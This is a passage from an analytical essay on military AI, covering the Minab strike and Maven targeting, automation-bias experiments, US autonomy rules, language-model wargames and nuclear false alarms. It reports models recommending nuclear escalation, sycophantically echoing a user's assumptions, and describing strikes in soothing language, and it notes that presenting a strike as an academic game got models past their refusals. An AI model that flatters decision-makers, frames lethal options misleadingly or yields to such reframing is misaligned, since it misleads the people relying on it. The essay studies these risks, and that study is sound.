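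AI could well have detected the error, but it is much less certain that this would have prevented the strike. According to US officials, an analyst had already identified the school, and the targeting platform had shown a warning that records were old. An extra AI check would have helped only if its result had reached the commanders and they had been unwilling or unable to ignore it.

### Changes since the strike

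Even so, The Decoder reports that part of the planned remedy is more AI, which is supposed to close the gaps that investigators found. A program could address the 2019 failure directly by searching analysts' notes in every system, finding the one about Minab and attaching it to the target record. But more alerts would do little about the commanders' choice in February 2026. A stricter rule would automatically take a site off the target list when its last check is too old, and keep it off until someone checks it again. That would leave commanders with fewer targets at the start of a war, when they want them most.

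The House bill's requirement for a non-AI source might not have helped at Minab either, because people wrote the old database record, which made it a non-AI source.

Other reported changes could make the original problem worse. After a strike, the military normally carries out a battle damage assessment in three stages. Analysts finished the first two within a week and found that the United States was responsible. The third, a full review of the relevant intelligence usually done by the Defense Intelligence Agency, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. They also said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with those involved, although the material could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third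 stage. Avoiding a second inquiry may be reasonable, but it is a poor reason to keep the lessons from people who were still choosing targets.

Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He also said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers do not supply them. If the same database contains other wrong records, targeting programs will keep using them until someone corrects them.

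### The sceptical argument after Minab

The case supports the sceptics' first two premises. No account suggests that Maven had goals of its own, and the fatal mistake came from a record that people had written and failed to update. But the second premise, that AI acts only on human input, is much less reassuring when that input is ten years out of date.

The third premise, that humans keep the decision to use force, also appears to be literally true, and Bloomberg's account of Maven is consistent with it. But the Minab strike undermines the reassurance that sceptics draw from this premise. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had a warning and the authority to wait, and they approved the strike anyway.

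The Minab strike shows that software without independent thought, under human control and apparently working as designed, can be involved in an error that kills more than a hundred children. It cannot show that AI made American targeting worse, because the same outdated record might have led to the same deaths without any AI.

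## The human check on machine advice

A person who must approve each strike can stop a machine's error only by refusing. There was an approval step at Minab, but commanders reportedly went ahead despite a warning that their records were out of date. The protection this step gives depends on how people usually treat advice from software and whether their superiors give them a fair chance to disagree with it.

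### What a reviewer needs

A useful check requires time, information that did not come from the machine, and the authority to reject its advice. Armed forces buy software like Maven largely to save time and staff. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. The larger staff did much besides checking targets, but it included more people who might notice something odd.

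US forces in Iran struck about 500 targets a day at the start of the 2026 war, or one about every three minutes. Each check could take longer than that, because staff can check many targets at once. If a careful check took one person an hour, 500 targets would require 500 hours of work a day, or about 42 people on 12-hour shifts. A team of 20 would be too small, because each person would have to work 25 hours a day.

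More time helps little if the reviewer sees only what the software has selected. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) worry that this dependence continues after a strike, when the data systems that informed the decision also supply the evidence of its effects. If a record wrongly lists a clinic as a barracks and the damage report relies on that record, the strike looks like a success and nobody corrects the entry.

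A reviewer's authority to reject a machine's advice depends on more than rank. Reviewers may have every right to refuse a target but be under strong pressure to approve it if their superiors want a longer target list by morning. Training can also discourage refusal, as it did with the Patriot crews whom the Army had taught to trust their system.

### Trusting advice too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can cause errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a farm truck because the software labelled it a rocket launcher. It can also cause errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, a planner might find no match on an outdated no-strike list and look no further. Errors of omission are harder to guard against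 because there is nothing on the screen to question.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, in which a person rejects correct advice from a machine. People can do this even after seeing evidence that the machine is more reliable than they are. It can also cause deaths, for instance if a crew dismisses a correct missile warning or a drone team ignores software that has spotted a bystander.

If a commander teaches reviewers to doubt every machine recommendation, they will catch more bad ones but also reject more good ones. Researchers therefore look for calibration, meaning trust that rises and falls with the machine's accuracy.

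### The West Point experiment

Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin describe their study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took an online test in which they had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

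Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They were then tested on ten pictures, with either 7 or 10 seconds for each. Five were easier, with enough of the aircraft visible to work out the answer, and five were harder because one of the three features could be completely hidden.

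After each answer, the participant usually received advice and could then change the answer or keep it. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions said the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing", and the researchers randomized whether the advice was right. These three variables produced eight conditions. In a ninth, the participant was told that the team could not be reached, got no advice and could not change the answer.

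The main results cover AI advice on the easier pictures, where people could check the advice for themselves.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following wrong advice when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

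The table gives each group two rates for following wrong advice, based on different sets of trials. The lower rates, 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public, are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The higher rates come from a statistical model of 870 trials in which the AI was wrong. About half of all advice was wrong, so leaving out the rest roughly doubles the rates. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Its margins of error are fairly wide, at 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, but they do not overlap.

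The higher rates are more useful for judging a human check, because a check matters only when the machine is wrong. Even these rates are probably too low, because the 870 trials include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI. With two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. If first answers were right about as often in the test as in practice, cadets gave up a correct answer in roughly one in ten of the trials where wrong advice could mislead them, and the public in roughly one in three. These are rough estimates, because the test differed from the practice. The public's 52% accuracy is also barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

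The researchers treat the 44% and 45% as algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The evidence for this is weak. The 516 cadet trials are roughly the number expected if the researchers counted every easier picture with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with the cadet. About 258 of those would then have come with right advice. If 229 of those were real rejections, cadets rejected right advice almost nine times in ten, which is hard to believe of people who scored 77% in practice. More likely, many had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

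*What is Human in Judgment?* also found that the adviser's reputation affected cadets more than the public. Across all conditions, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made little difference to either group. The adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other, so the label gave cadets no reason to trust it more. The paper presents their response as good calibration, which it would be in ordinary life but was not in this experiment. A recognition model that did well in desert trials would carry a similarly misleading label if it were then used in a jungle.

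### The nine-country study

The 702 members of the public came from an earlier survey that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024. In that survey, 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia took the same aircraft test. They were more likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as well tested.

According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the survey found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those with more knowledge and experience were better at judging how much to trust it. Few people knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about it correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

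The comparison with the public doesn't confirm that the cadets did better because of their education in AI. In the statistical model, being at West Point significantly predicted whether people followed wrong advice, but their background in AI did not. The cadets' better results could be due to military training, the kind of person West Point admits, or the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became familiar. The cadets were also volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited finished the survey.

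### Differences between the test and a war

The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, an advantage that many users of targeting software lack. A Maven user looks at an image on which the software has already drawn a yellow box. People who see the machine's answer first may never form one of their own to defend. Users of real targeting software could therefore defer to it more than the experiment suggests.

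The test also couldn't measure errors of omission, such as a reviewer missing a school because nothing on the screen marks it as one, because participants without advice had no chance to revise their answers. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, for a bonus worth 0.1% of the marks in a course. Nobody was tired or under fire, and no superior was waiting for the answer. Experienced officers might do better than cadets because they know what real aircraft and real mistakes look like, or worse because they have spent years working with systems that are nearly always right.

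*What is Human in Judgment?* also distinguishes a person's bias from an organisation's orders. If official procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, someone who obeys is not showing a psychological weakness, and testing individuals will not reveal the problem.

### When the machine is usually right

A more accurate system makes fewer errors, but people may catch a smaller share of them. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 research review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. This is partly because someone who checks 200 recommendations and finds them all correct comes to see checking as a waste of time.

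Anyone can reject an absurd mistake, such as a cloud labeled as a school bus. As engineers remove these mistakes, the ones that remain are more likely to look plausible, such as a wrong description of a real building.

A more reliable system can lead to more wrongful strikes if its users check it less carefully and handle more recommendations. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a poor system recommends 100 strikes a day and 20 are wrong. Its users expect errors and catch 18, so 2 get through. A much better system makes one error in every 200 recommendations, but its users have relaxed and catch only a fifth of the errors. At 100 recommendations a day, an average of 0.4 errors get through, so the better system is still much safer. But if its speed lets the army handle 1,000 recommendations a day, it makes an average of 5 errors and 4 get through, twice as many as with the poor system.

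The experiments provide little evidence about this danger because their AI was wrong about half the time. A more realistic test would need hundreds of correct recommendations before the first bad one, which is hard to fit into a 12-minute survey.

### More decisions than people can make

Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, argue that human approval will break down in a fast, large war even if every individual is careful. Software will produce decisions faster than people can make them, and people will find ways to clear the resulting queue, though a person will still appear to be in charge. Some will bundle decisions, so that one approval covers many recommendations that nobody has read separately. Others will accept whatever the machine proposes. A few may change the settings without permission, perhaps to let the software handle more cases automatically or show less detail.

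Their main example of deference is the Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each Lavender target and called himself "a stamp of approval". *What is Human in Judgment?* says the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and attributes how Israel used the system to the level of confidence commanders chose to accept. If that is right, the reviewers' haste mattered less than their commanders' policy.

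Hill and Gerras conclude that AI systems able to kill without human intervention are "probably inevitable". They add that a machine designed to consider risks to people might make more compassionate choices than a person using a machine that only advises. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others, which found that people judged job applicants as less capable of complex thought and emotion when told that an algorithm had selected them. Whether this also applies to military targets is unknown, but it would be a worrying side effect of advisory software.

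Their account of overload is persuasive, but their conclusion follows only if commanders cannot slow down and the machine alone would make fewer serious errors than a hurried person using it. An enemy sets the pace when missiles are already in the air, but in a planned bombing campaign the attacker largely sets it, and commanders can hold back strikes on targets that nobody has had time to check. This makes the first strike smaller, which may be a real military loss. That loss could be severe in the kind of war Hill and Gerras are writing about, a high-intensity war against a capable enemy.

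### What US rules require

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Its central requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 announcement adds that people who authorise or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, and that the weapons must have performed well under realistic conditions. Allies phrase their rules differently. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, counts three different wordings among Australia's coalition partners.

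The 2012 version already covered over-reliance in general terms. It listed human error and "human-machine interaction failures" among the causes of unintended attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted at the time.

The American rule is looser than people often assume. Annett and Giordano write that the directive mandates human involvement in all operational engagements, but "appropriate levels" of judgment need not mean that a person approves each one. Horowitz directed the Pentagon office behind the 2023 revision before he worked on the West Point study. When the revision was released, he said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive leaves "appropriate" undefined and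 lets high-level officials waive the required review of a new weapon "in cases of urgent military need".

The directive also does not cover autonomous systems that the Pentagon does not consider weapon systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Software that recommends a target but fires nothing seems to fall into that category. The best-known American rule on human judgment may therefore not cover the software most likely to influence that judgment. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would help close the gap.

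On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requiring annual reviews after that. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions and warns that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

On 10 June, the US Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon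 to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Those records could be the most useful part, because investigators could use them to see how long reviewers spent on each target and how often they refused, provided the Pentagon recorded the human decisions as well as the machine's. But the draft assigns checking that systems work in realistic conditions to a Pentagon testing office whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also points out that the bill does not specify what human judgment would look like, so an officer who clicks "approve" after a glance could still count as exercising it.

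### Training and independent checks

Governments mostly propose training users to avoid automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024, which includes a call for training users to understand a system's limits and avoid this bias. The West Point results are consistent with such training working, but they can't prove it, because the researchers compared cadets with civilians rather than trained cadets with similar untrained ones.

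Changing how people work with the software has somewhat better support. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Adding an explanation to each recommendation is less dependable, because explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

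A targeting cell could have analysts record their own judgement of an image before the software shows its label, as participants did in the aircraft test. It could also plant wrong recommendations and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve every recommendation, including the planted ones, their commander will know that the check isn't working. The planted errors would also give reviewers regular practice at finding mistakes, which they rarely get when the system is reliable.

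Independent verification, which the House bill would require, is the more direct remedy for wrong data, as long as the second source is recent and does not draw on the same record. Armed forces can order such checks because, as Kahn notes, they closely control their users' training and procedures. The obstacle is time, since a commander who wants an hour's check on every target has to find more reviewers or strike fewer targets.

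## Language models as advisers in a crisis

Language models can produce advice on how to respond to a crisis within seconds and give reasons for it. Such advice is harder to check than the label on a suspected target, which an analyst can compare with a recent photograph, because experts often disagree about the right response and nobody can see what would have happened if a leader had chosen differently.

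### How a prompt becomes advice

A language model writes its advice one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model uses the prompt and the text written so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

Suppose an officer describes a border clash to a language model and asks what to do. After the words "The best response is to", the model might give "negotiate" a probability of 50%, "mobilise" 30% and "strike" 20%. One run in five would continue with "strike". Each later word depends on the words before it, so the rest of that answer would probably argue for striking. An officer who asked only once would see a confident argument for a strike and no sign that the model usually recommends something else.

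A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the answer. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 0.5 it squares them, so "strike" falls from 20% to about 11% and "negotiate" rises from 50% to about 66%. A lower temperature makes the answers more alike but no better. If "strike" had been the most probable word, the same change would have made it more probable.

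The probabilities also depend on everything in the prompt, including the role it gives the model, the wording and the order of the information. Two officers who describe the same clash differently may therefore get different advice.

### Different answers to the same question

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured how much language models' answers vary. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that could escalate. In those 76, the models advised a nuclear-armed state and chose among not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Eight models from American and Chinese companies answered each version of each question five times.

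A model's five answers to the same escalation question all matched only 43% of the time, and 24% of the time they mixed nuclear and non-nuclear choices. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, with five matching answers on 72% of questions, compared with 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2. But Gemini also chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers.

The researchers shuffled the options each time, which let them see whether position mattered. On arms control questions, which had two options, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick picked whichever came second 65% of the time. The effect was much smaller on escalation questions.

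The country the model advised made a larger difference. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser would take them into account. They also added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This significantly raised the rate at which three of the eight models chose nuclear options, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

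The language of the prompt can affect a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. When the two sides were level, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs.

Touchent then tested a version in which the model's side was already winning. With an ordinary English prompt, Claude launched in 40% of runs. Adding an instruction to reason in English, which was unrelated to strategy, raised the rate to 93%. When the same English prompt included an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons gives more attention to their victims, which is plausible but unproven. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, regardless of language.

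### What armed forces use language models for

The documented uses are more ordinary than these tests. Besides the searches and pattern-finding in Maven, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* lists several American programmes. Anthropic's Claude summarised intelligence on a classified network. Defense Llama, which Scale AI adapted from Meta's Llama 3 for military users, suggests courses of action and analyses adversaries. Thunderforge, a planning prototype, is meant to draft operations plans and orders and compare possible plans in automated wargames. The British government has tried language models in training and intelligence tools.

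Much of this evidence comes from contracts and announcements, which show what governments wanted to buy but rarely how often officers use a model's draft or how much they change it. None of the listed programmes has a language model deciding by itself whether to use force.

A model's summary or draft can still influence a decision about war. But a test in which a model plays a president with nuclear weapons doesn't show what happens when a staff officer asks it for a two-page summary.

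### Wargames between models

Researchers began testing language models in simulated crises before armed forces had adopted them widely. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models play the leaders of eight invented nations. According to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, they tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all the models escalated at first and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, although peaceful actions were more common.

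In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed. Many later studies lack such a comparison with humans.

The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a warning that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack.

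On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers that ranked them.

The table shows how often each model reached four levels of the ladder. Each model made 14 appearances because it played both sides of one game.

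| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Signalling can mean just announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration". Tactical use means a nuclear strike on a military target, and a strategic threat means threatening major cities.

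No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or retreat. The mildest action they chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices.

### What the 95% figure counts

News reports often said that the models used nuclear weapons 95% of the time. The paper uses that figure for both nuclear signalling and nuclear use. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games (20 of 21), and Payne also writes that 95% of games "saw tactical nuclear use". King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure for signalling in its headline and quotes Payne using it for tactical nuclear use.

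The count of tactical nuclear use may be slightly too high, because it includes every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher actions are only threats. A model that threatened to destroy cities without firing anything would therefore count as having used a tactical weapon. Payne notes that models made such a threat three times before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Some of those games may have included a real strike later, so the paper's figures don't show how many games had no real strike.

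Under both meanings, the 95% figure is a share of games, not decisions. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, writes that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", which could easily be read as a share of decisions. An average game had about 16 turns, or 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice independently had a 10% chance of reaching the tactical level, about 96% of games (1 − 0.9³¹) would include at least one such choice. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, even the most aggressive model went that high in at most 11% of its choices, which would still be an alarming rate for a human leader.

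Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026) both report that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons. In the full paper, however, the 25% covers all nuclear-level actions, including signalling. For actions at or above the tactical level, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another. On any of these figures, nuclear escalation rarely made the other side back down.

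### Advice on ordinary targets

Most military planning concerns conventional weapons, and a model's advice about using them could break the law without starting a nuclear war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 for this risk in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. Two of its measures count how often a model attacked civilian targets and dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces. The other two measure the average and the highest civilian harm from the strikes the model chose.

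All three models attacked some civilian targets, which breaks the legal rule of distinction between civilian and military objects. The breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini, so an armed force's choice of model may affect how much harm its plans allow. The average harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that a test of only the first few turns would not have shown.

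Toby Drinkall, who designed the benchmark, used publicly available models and doesn't claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. His results are a good reason to test those versions over many turns before officers rely on them.

### Whether the tests predict real advice

Critics have good reason to call these scenarios artificial. In Payne's game, territory moved towards whichever side chose the higher action on the escalation ladder, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. The victory conditions did not count civilian deaths. Some prompts also encouraged escalation. In the scenario about an imminent enemy attack, both sides' prompts included the words "Success requires decisive nuclear action". A model that tries to win such a game has a strong reason to escalate and almost no reason to concede.

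The game also included random accidents, which could only make an action more extreme. They caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical nuclear strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into attacks on cities. The LessWrong post is right that these two cases don't show that GPT-5.2 was willing to start an all-out nuclear war, although the tactical strikes it chose would already be a catastrophe.

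But the rules don't explain everything, because models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. It reached the tactical level in 17% of its appearances in games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne thinks the deadline caused the change, but he acknowledges that he can't fully separate its effect from that of the scenarios. The scenarios with deadlines also included threats of a first strike and the overthrow of the government.

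Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer another explanation for the escalation. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to make their threats believable, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. They would rather use models to help write scenarios and suggest how an adversary might respond. Their objection limits what we can conclude about human leaders from Payne's study, but an armed force needs evidence about models before it takes their advice.

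A newer benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, which had no game to win, found much less nuclear use. Every model, including GPT-5.2, which Payne also tested, chose nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers. The models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. The two studies used different scenarios and mostly different models, so the gap has more than one possible cause, but it suggests that the high rate of nuclear use in Payne's games owes much to their design. The finding that models readily make nuclear threats is better supported, since it appears in both studies.

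Some researchers see sensitivity to the prompt as a problem that users can fix. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated a version of Rivera's wargame with one small model, Mistral-7B, and proposed changes in temperature and wording to control escalation. In a simulated dispute over Greenland, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that prompts emphasising norms strongly reduced escalation. These results also mean that careless wording could increase escalation. An officer writing in a hurry and expecting an attack is unlikely to produce a neutral prompt.

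Wording can also get around a model's refusals. Several models would not answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented it as a move in an academic game, and all nine models took part. The game framing makes the test less realistic, but a military planner might also call an exercise a game.

A more serious gap is that Payne's games included no general or diplomat who could object to a model's choice. Singer argues that political leaders would neither hand a launch decision to AI nor blindly follow its advice. Payne also writes that "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT", but he thinks the results matter because models are starting to support human strategists. Human advisers might reject an extreme recommendation, or automation bias might lead them to accept it. None of these newer studies measured whether people who receive a model's advice make more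 dangerous choices than people who don't. Jensen and colleagues list this among the questions for future research.

Payne's percentages for GPT-5.2 may not apply to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has released since the tests. Newer models may be more restrained, but the large differences between models of the same generation are a reason to test each one before use. An armed force would also have to repeat the tests after every update.

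### How advice can mislead

A model can affect a decision through the options it lists. If it drafts three plans for a strike and none for negotiation, a commander can choose freely among them and still end up striking. Jensen and colleagues reran some questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. In 14 of 24 answers about arms control, the models rejected both original options and proposed conditional cooperation, an answer the original questions had not allowed.

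The description of an option can also mislead. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 called a series of nuclear strikes "a controlled but decisive matching move". A careful reader would see every nuclear strike in the plan, but words like "controlled" make it sound safer than it is, since nobody can promise that the enemy will show equal restraint.

Summaries can leave out uncertainty. Suppose one unconfirmed source reports that missile launchers may have left their base. A model condensing 40 reports into a page could shorten this to "launchers have left their base", and the commander would mistake a possibility for a fact. A similar loss could have occurred in another of Payne's games, in which Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might "mask the actual transition to a strategic strike" but forecast only another threat. Anyone who received only the forecast would have missed the warning.

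Models also often agree with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate answers higher when they match their own views. A general who asks "How should we respond to the enemy's preparations for an attack?" assumes that the enemy is preparing one. A sycophantic model may plan for the attack without pointing out that the enemy's troop movements could be an exercise.

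Payne's transcripts contain something close to sycophancy, though none of these studies set out to measure it. In one game, Claude justified a nuclear threat partly by citing the scenario's instruction that "this opportunity may not come again". If a model similarly repeats a leader's own assumption in a well-argued memo, the leader may mistake it for independent support.

Staff can reduce some of these risks by asking a model the same question several times, in different words and without revealing which answer their commander prefers. They can then tell the commander how the answers split. Asking several officers for their views adds less protection if they all consulted the same model, because the model may be the reason they agree.

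## Nuclear warning and the decision to launch

A leader usually has hours or days to consider advice in a crisis, but may have only minutes to respond to a warning that missiles are already in the air. Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, communications, people and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. Computers in these systems have produced false warnings of attack, including in 1979, 1980 and 1983. None of those computers used machine learning, but the cases show where a false warning can start and what can stop it.

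### From sensor to leader

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American missile warning system for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes how the system worked at the time. Satellites gave the first sign of a launch by detecting the heat of a burning rocket motor. Ground radars detected the missile itself some minutes later. Computers analysed the data and sent the results to four command posts, where officers interpreted them.

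NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command in a mountain in Colorado, was responsible for the warning. The other posts were the Pentagon's command center, its backup in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. If a signal looked suspicious, the duty officers held a conference call. A more serious signal led to a second type of call, with senior commanders. A third type would have brought in the president.

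From the start of 1979 to the end of June 1980, the posts held 3,850 calls of the first type, 147 of which concerned a possible threat to North America. Four signals led to the second type of call. When the senators reported in October 1980, nobody had ever held a call of the third type.

A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could have taken much less. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, says satellites would have given 25 to 30 minutes' warning and the older radars about 15. Officers would have used some of that time to assess the warning and reach the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, reportedly estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Singer puts the traditional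 window at 15 to 30 minutes, but that includes time to verify the attack.

The Soviet chain worked differently. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that an alarm went to the General Staff, whose duty officer would call the country's leaders. If they agreed, they could send a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

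The United States kept the option of launching its land-based missiles before incoming ones could destroy them, a policy called launch on warning. A false alarm is most dangerous under this policy because leaders would have to act before anything had exploded. Russia's published doctrine has also allowed launch on warning since 2020, although Podvig doubts that Russia's basic procedures have changed.

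### Test data on the live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. In an explanation for President Carter, forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that a simulated attack meant for testing had entered the live warning display. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, and the computers automatically passed it to other command centers.

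The alarm ended because SAC and the Pentagon received some satellite and radar data directly from the sensors. Within a minute, their officers saw that this data didn't match NORAD's display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but working radars had detected none. According to Brown, officers judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, possibly because it counts from when the test data appeared until NORAD's formal assessment.

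Ten fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, without the president on board. Kimball (2019) writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had a reason to sound reassuring, but he wrote to the president within two weeks of the event and had access to the commands involved.

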